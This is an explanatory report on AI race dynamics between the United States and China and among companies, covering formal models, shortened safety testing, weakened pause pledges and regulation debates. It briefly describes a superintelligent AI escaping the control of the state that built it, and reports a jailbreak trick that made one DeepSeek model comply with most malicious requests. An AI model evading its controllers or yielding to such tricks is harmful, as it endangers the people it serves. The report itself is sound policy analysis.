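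Rendall and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing information with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's progress, hoping that the United States would give up. The Americans sped up instead, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A false belief about a rival's lead can thus start a race that the facts don't justify. The researchers point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments could easily make the same mistake.

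### When safety work helps and when it backfires

Both models assume that safety always costs speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer divide its compute between performance and safety:

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here p is performance, and X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety. In this model s is the odds, not the probability, of avoiding a disaster. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, while α and β measure how strongly extra compute improves the results. The "safety tax", θ, measures how much harder an AI system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. It can be zero or negative if performance and safety go together, as in a self-driving car, where avoiding crashes is part of performing well.

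Cheaper compute makes a race between identical developers more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29 percent when θ is 2 and double when θ is −1.

Jensen and colleagues also find that making compute very cheap for one developer can bring the risk close to zero, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. A small subsidy, however, can raise the risk. Export controls also make compute cheaper for one side than for the other, so if the result carries over, a modest American advantage could be more dangerous than either equality or a very large lead.

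In the basic model, a wider gap always makes the race safer, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study states that can either use a new technology at once or wait until they understand its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower waits unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on using the technology at once, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. China, at about six months behind, looks more like a capable follower than one that is far behind.

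Safer technology can also lead states to take more risks. In a hypothetical example, two states use a weak AI system with a 5 percent chance of disaster because a more powerful one has a 30 percent chance. Safety researchers then halve the risk of the powerful system. Both states switch to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 15 percent. If the researchers had reduced the risk to 3 percent, everyone would have been safer. When both states already use their most powerful systems, any safety improvement lowers the risk, so the example is not an argument against safety research in that kind of race.

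### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

Teams in the basic model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change how fast they develop AI at any time. In their model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

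Suppose two firms' profits grow 20 percent a year if both race and 10 percent if both keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both are better off holding back once that risk exceeds 10 percent a year, which is the growth they would give up. Each might still be tempted to race while the other held back. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable if the risk is low, and only restraint is stable if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

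Secrecy can make a race safer if the race is unavoidable, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but it also makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide their best models for a while, a firm that broke an understanding not to race could build a larger lead before its rival noticed.

Faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be too irrational ever to stop. If the firms have very little trust in each other, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

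*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the darker conclusion that rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Its argument depends on leaders regarding coming second as infinitely bad, in which case no risk of disaster will deter them. Armstrong and colleagues left such extreme enmity out of their model. How far danger can restrain a race therefore depends partly on whether leaders fear a disaster more than a rival's victory.

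### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. If both assumptions are true, the paper sees three dangers in racing.

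The first danger is war, since a rival might attack the project before it was complete, as in the MAIM proposal. Secrecy would not prevent this, because a rival that can spy on the project can keep up with it, while one that can't has more reason to attack. The second danger is losing control. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it, and it would probably have improved too quickly for anyone to develop reliable safeguards. The third danger is that whoever controlled the AI would have the same overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

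These dangers change the structure of the game. People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which racing pays better whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* rejects this picture too. Katzke and Futerman propose a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
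|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better if p is above about 11 percent, so even weak inspections might give states enough confidence. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50 percent. If a state valued racing alone at more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that wanted dominance and was confident of controlling its AI might well value it that highly, so the conclusion depends largely on the premise that states care mainly about survival.

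Even a government that wants only to survive may race if it distrusts its rival. In an example from the paper, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds the superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI by its enormous data centres. They may be too optimistic, since companies already train commercial models in data centres that large. Katzke and Futerman also admit that training across many sites would make checking harder. They give little reason to avoid ordinary competition, such as bringing AI into factories, which doesn't depend on a decisive military advantage.

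### When widening the gap provokes the rival

The basic model's most important limit for policy is that it takes the gap as given. In the formula s = Δ/e, a wider gap (Δ) raises the leader's safety level (s), but policies that widen the gap, such as export controls, can also increase enmity (e). If a policy raised Δ from 0.2 to 0.3 and e from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. A policy makes the race safer only if it increases the gap proportionally more than it increases enmity. This is less of a concern if the two countries are already as hostile as they can be.

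The rival may also respond by investing more, which would narrow the gap again. The model also assumes that everyone is already racing. If China is not yet trying to reach superintelligence first, as Rendall and colleagues believe, the United States has no competitor and could choose complete safety. A policy that drew China into the race would lower the leader's safety level to Δ/e, however much it slowed China. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

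A leader could instead reward a rival for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* models a leader that shares other technical discoveries with a follower that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the leader has little reason to share if the follower is very close behind. A policy of keeping China well behind could therefore make a later bargain easier, unless the policy had already convinced Beijing that it had to race.

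### What it would take to test the models

There is little direct evidence on how racing affects safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but increased their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

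In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had made one in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. Unlike in the models, a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

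To test the formula on real developers, researchers would have to measure each part of it. Benchmarks give the gap in months, though mostly for released models. Companies could record how long each precaution delays a release, which would show how much time a follower could save by skipping it. AI catastrophes have not happened, so researchers cannot estimate s by counting them and would need substitutes, such as the share of compute and staff devoted to safety, the number of skipped tests and reports of near misses. Enmity is the hardest to measure, because governments have reasons to exaggerate or hide how much they would mind losing.

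Even with good measurements, researchers could wrongly conclude that close races weaken precautions if something else, such as pressure from investors, caused both. Sudden changes in the gap would be more informative. Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought China closer to the frontier in July 2026, so researchers with access to American companies' records could compare how long those companies spent testing models before Kimi K3's release and after it. To find out whether export controls provoke China to race, they would need to know when Beijing decided to spend more on frontier AI and what it had planned before each new restriction.

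## What the evidence shows about competition and dangerous development

Companies and governments openly give rivalry as a reason for weakening safety promises and opposing regulation. There is much less evidence that this has made AI itself more dangerous. The best-documented pressure comes from competition between companies, most of them American, rather than between the United States and China.

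### What would count as evidence

A developer in a race might release a model early, test it less, loosen its own safety rules or help to defeat a law that would have restrained it. These actions are evidence against racing only if rivalry caused them. Developers also hurry because investors want revenue, and a legislature may reject a law because it is badly written.

It also matters whether the cause was companies such as OpenAI and Google competing for customers or the United States and China competing for power. An agreement between the two governments might not relieve the commercial pressure, and two American companies that agreed to slow down could not make the Chinese government do the same.

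A finding is "documented" here if the public record shows that something changed and that the people responsible gave rivalry as a reason. It is "suggestive" if the change is real but its link to rivalry or danger is inferred, and "conjectural" if it rests mainly on theory or analogy. Even documented reasons call for some caution, because a company that wants to move fast has a motive to blame its competitors.

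### Shorter tests

The clearest report of reduced testing is the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). It reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to examine the company's newest models, down from months. GPT-4's testers had about six months before its launch in 2023, but some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

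Testing time is an imperfect measure of thoroughness, since an automated test can do in an afternoon what once took a team a week. But testers find some dangerous abilities only after weeks of learning how to get the most out of a model, and automation helps less with that. The finding is suggestive, but it rests on anonymous sources at one company, and nobody has shown that OpenAI missed a serious danger as a result. If shorter testing did raise the risk, the cause was commercial pressure.

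### Promises to stop

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the leading developers' early safety policies set conditions for halting both development and deployment if their safeguards were too weak for the risks.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, that allows it to relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

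There is a reasonable argument for this clause when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, blocking the same help in another protects few people. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because one company's uncontrollable AI does not make a second one safer. If every developer adopted such a clause, each would only have to do better than the least careful of them.

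Anthropic changed its promises more fundamentally. Since 2023, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

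The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until early June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting alternative. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023 and is not neutral, but anyone can check its finding by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

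It is documented that companies weakened their commitments and gave rivalry as a reason, but the evidence that this increased danger is only suggestive. No developer is publicly known to have halted a frontier training run under the old pledges, so it is unclear whether the companies would have kept them. If a company would have broken a pledge anyway, dropping it changes little, except that outsiders lose a standard for judging the company.

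The institute notes that the same four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Geopolitical rivalry is a more likely cause here, since the customers are armed forces, but military contracts also bring in money.

### Whether competition always lowers standards

For its index, the institute asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators. The table groups the results by country, counting Google DeepMind as American because it has an American owner.

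| Developer | Country | Overall | Safety policies | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | United States | F | D | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |
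| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

The three strongest developers have the best grades, and companies trying to catch up have most of the worst ones. The strongest developers are also in the closest contest, so they would have the worst grades if competition at the frontier simply drove standards down. The pattern fits the race model's prediction that followers cut corners, but the leaders also have more money for safety teams and face more public attention. Nationality explains only part of the pattern, since xAI scored below two of the three Chinese developers and Mistral came last.

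Competition can encourage safety testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists competitive pressure, reputation and the law among the reasons most leading developers do some safety tests. For example, a bank may pay more for a model that is less likely to leak its data. But few customers can judge whether a developer will be able to control a far more capable system in two years. No company got better than a D+ on existential safety, which covers that problem. Commercial competition therefore seems to help with the dangers customers can see but do little about the rest, though the evidence is only suggestive.

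### What Chinese developers publish

Anthropic argues that a close race between American and Chinese developers would push both to release models without prudent testing. It adds that Chinese safety practice already lags. It says that as of 2025 only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

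China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results...* (2026) summarises a later, larger count by SemiAnalysis, covering 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026.

| Safety information | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Published result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

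The nine models in the second row are among the 31 in the first. The percentages look far worse than three out of 13 because they are based on every release, probably including many minor versions, whereas Anthropic's figure includes any company that has published even one result. Neither count includes tests that companies ran privately.

Tests of the models also show weaker safeguards. Anthropic cites CAISI's finding that when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a more recent finding by the nonprofit SaferAI that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was set. Since GLM-5.2 is open-weight, users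 could have removed its safeguards even if it had refused.

These weaknesses are documented, but it is conjecture that rivalry with the United States causes them. China's field of AI safety is younger and its developers have less money, which could also explain them. If the race were driving Chinese standards down, they should have fallen as competition intensified, yet the latest changes are mostly improvements. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* reported no known case of outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned, came out in November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no right to review or veto the findings. The version number suggests that the model dates from 13 August, so the testing probably still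 took place after release.

Chinese companies have also made promises, with disputed results. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, closely modelled on those that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul version had fulfilled it by October 2025, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. Elmgren, Singer and Guest also found it worrying that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments. A reader replied that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had recently reported on how it was carrying out the first.

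### Race talk and the law

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that the belief survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

American bills and orders support part of this. In January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set out to remove earlier AI policies that his administration considered barriers to American leadership. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration as determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted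 99 to one to remove the ban. In September California passed a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Companies make the same argument. In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the bloc's planned AI law, though he soon said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI had commercial objections to strict rules before it made this argument about China, which supports Abiri's suspicion but does not prove it.

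Officials and companies do use the race as an argument against regulation, but it is less clear whether the argument decides what becomes law, since it failed to save the ten-year ban. Rivalry also leads to new controls. The US government wanted to free developers from state laws, but it also suspended foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and restricted chips for data centres that serve Chinese customers. It has been much more willing to regulate who can use American AI than how American companies test it.

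Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that speed without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects the first because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Such percentages are a poor measure of a lead, but the six-month lag in mid-2026 supports his point that leads are short. Leads may not stay short if AI takes over more of the research.

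On the second assumption, much of the research Abiri cites concerns environmental rules, which generally have little effect on competitiveness. AI rules may have a larger or smaller effect, depending on their design. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a new law makes it test each model for an extra month before release. The follower sees each new model a month later, and the leader's public lead falls to five months and stays there. A rule that slowed research by 10 percent would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years. A government worried about China therefore has much more reason to object to a rule that slows research than to one that delays releases.

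China also regulates AI while competing. The Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that Chinese companies had stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators, because of binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, as well as voluntary standards. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a regulation on AI companions that took effect in July 2026, after officials softened parts of the draft.

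China's rules are weaker on the most extreme risks. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework added the misuse of AI for biological and nuclear weapons to the risks it covers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but a standards body issued it as guidance, not law. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a change to the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for AI developers. Even so, China's example suggests that a country can compete in AI and regulate it at the same time.

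### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence that China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first, and that Americans who assume it is could lead it to start trying. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper he wrote with three colleagues, examines the role of technology companies as "power brokers" in the AI race.

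Chinese leaders' statements since then are ambiguous. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of the country's seven top officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025. President Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, calls this his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, but says it is unclear whether he meant what safety researchers mean by it.

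Other Chinese officials use "safety" mainly to mean state security. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quotes the state security minister, Chen Yixin, on threats to China's political and ideological security from "hostile forces" using AI. He also named Claude and GPT as tools that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. A minister with these concerns could conclude that China needs stronger models of its own just as easily as that everyone should slow down.

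The evidence shows that Chinese companies compete to build the best models and that their government wants faster progress. The claim that Beijing is racing to superintelligence remains conjecture. A secret project could exist, but Elmgren and colleagues describe a government interested mainly in economic growth and spreading AI, with frontier safety as a secondary concern. Whether Beijing is racing matters less for public safety than for diplomacy, since a company such as Moonshot can hurry for commercial reasons whatever Beijing's aims are.

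### Two races that outlasted their reasons

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in December. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

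People who worry about AI cite this as a warning that a project can continue after the reason for starting it has gone. The comparison has limits. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, so the project still had other reasons to continue. It also had one customer with wartime powers, whereas AI companies have investors and paying users who would keep them going even if China gave up.

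The Manhattan Project's best-known accidents do not show that racing makes people careless. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin each received a fatal dose of radiation while handling the same plutonium core, Daghlian a few days after Japan announced its surrender in August 1945 and Slotin in May 1946, so neither was hurrying to beat an enemy. Wartime habits may have contributed to the accidents, but overconfidence could equally explain them.

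The missile race that Khrushchev's boasts had helped to speed up also continued after the reason for it had gone. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed "missile gap" in 1960. Early in 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no such gap, and satellite photographs soon confirmed this. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then, factories, budgets and promises to Congress depended on the programme.

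Outsiders can test Chinese models and find that they are close, so the AI gap is not imaginary in the same way. The uncertainty is about intentions and unreleased models, which satellites cannot photograph. Extra missiles mainly threatened the other side, whereas a badly tested AI system could first harm the country that built it. Both episodes are well documented, but applying them to AI is conjectural. They do show that better information about a rival is not always enough to stop a race.

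### Developers that held back

Rivalry leaves developers some room for caution. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while it was in the lead. Chinese developers have since made smaller sacrifices while behind. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because it found the model was so good at exploiting software flaws. Two weeks is less than a tenth of China's six-month lag, but a company concerned only with speed would not have accepted the delay.

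In December MiniMax held back some abilities of its new open-weight model, M4, after finding that it could break published encryption schemes and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax is offering those abilities only to approved institutions inside China, which may be a precaution but also keeps them from foreign rivals. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) also reports that DeepSeek had just published stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in showing Chinese companies as responsible.

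American company leaders went further in their public statements. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index records that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three wanted the other major developers, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to stop first or defined what would trigger a pause.

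On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The case shows that antitrust law can be an obstacle to a slowdown, separate from any rivalry with China. It protects customers by making companies compete, but this also makes it risky for those companies to agree on a slower pace.

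The US and Chinese governments have also begun to talk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported the launch of an AI dialogue in May 2026. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

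The United States and China are talking, but they have not yet published a limit that either could break. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, explains part of the difficulty in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Beijing suspects that tests designed around American companies' closed models serve those companies, and Washington gets little reassurance from Chinese pledges that no outsider can check. Dong points out that Cold War arms control did not require trust, because each side could check on the other with satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections.

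### Whether a lead buys caution

Anthropic argues that a bigger lead would reduce the dangers of a close race by giving democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Critics reply that a country trying to get further ahead is racing, whatever it plans to do afterwards. How far this is true depends on how the country gains its lead. An American developer that skips tests to move faster takes the risk that the lead is supposed to reduce. Export controls and measures against distillation slow the follower instead, so they don't require any American company to be less careful. But they may make Beijing more determined to catch up.

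A lead is also useful for safety only if developers are willing to give up part of it. A country that is 12 months ahead can use three months for extra testing and still be nine months ahead, but the company with the best model has to agree to wait. The record so far is mixed. In the first half of 2026, when Chinese models were roughly six to eight months behind, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. It also dropped its promise to pause alone, and in June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests. Anthropic may have released Fable 5 because its safeguards were ready, because a competitor was close, or both.

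Anthropic also argues that China will be most willing to cooperate on safety when the United States is far ahead. The events of 2026 do not support this, since the September and November summits came after Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all but underground nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, but they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972, when they were close to parity. A weaker country may fear that an agreement would make its inferiority permanent, while a country far ahead may see no need for one. But the 2026 talks have produced too little to show that a narrow gap is better for cooperation, so both views remain conjecture.

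A lead over China also doesn't protect a careful American company from its American rivals, which can win its customers while it waits. A law requiring every American developer to do the same extra tests would remove much of that disadvantage, because none would fall behind the others by obeying it. The tests would shorten the lead over China, but a larger lead would make that easier to accept. A government that works for a long lead but rejects such a law, on the grounds that any delay is too dangerous, gives up the main safety benefit the lead could have provided.
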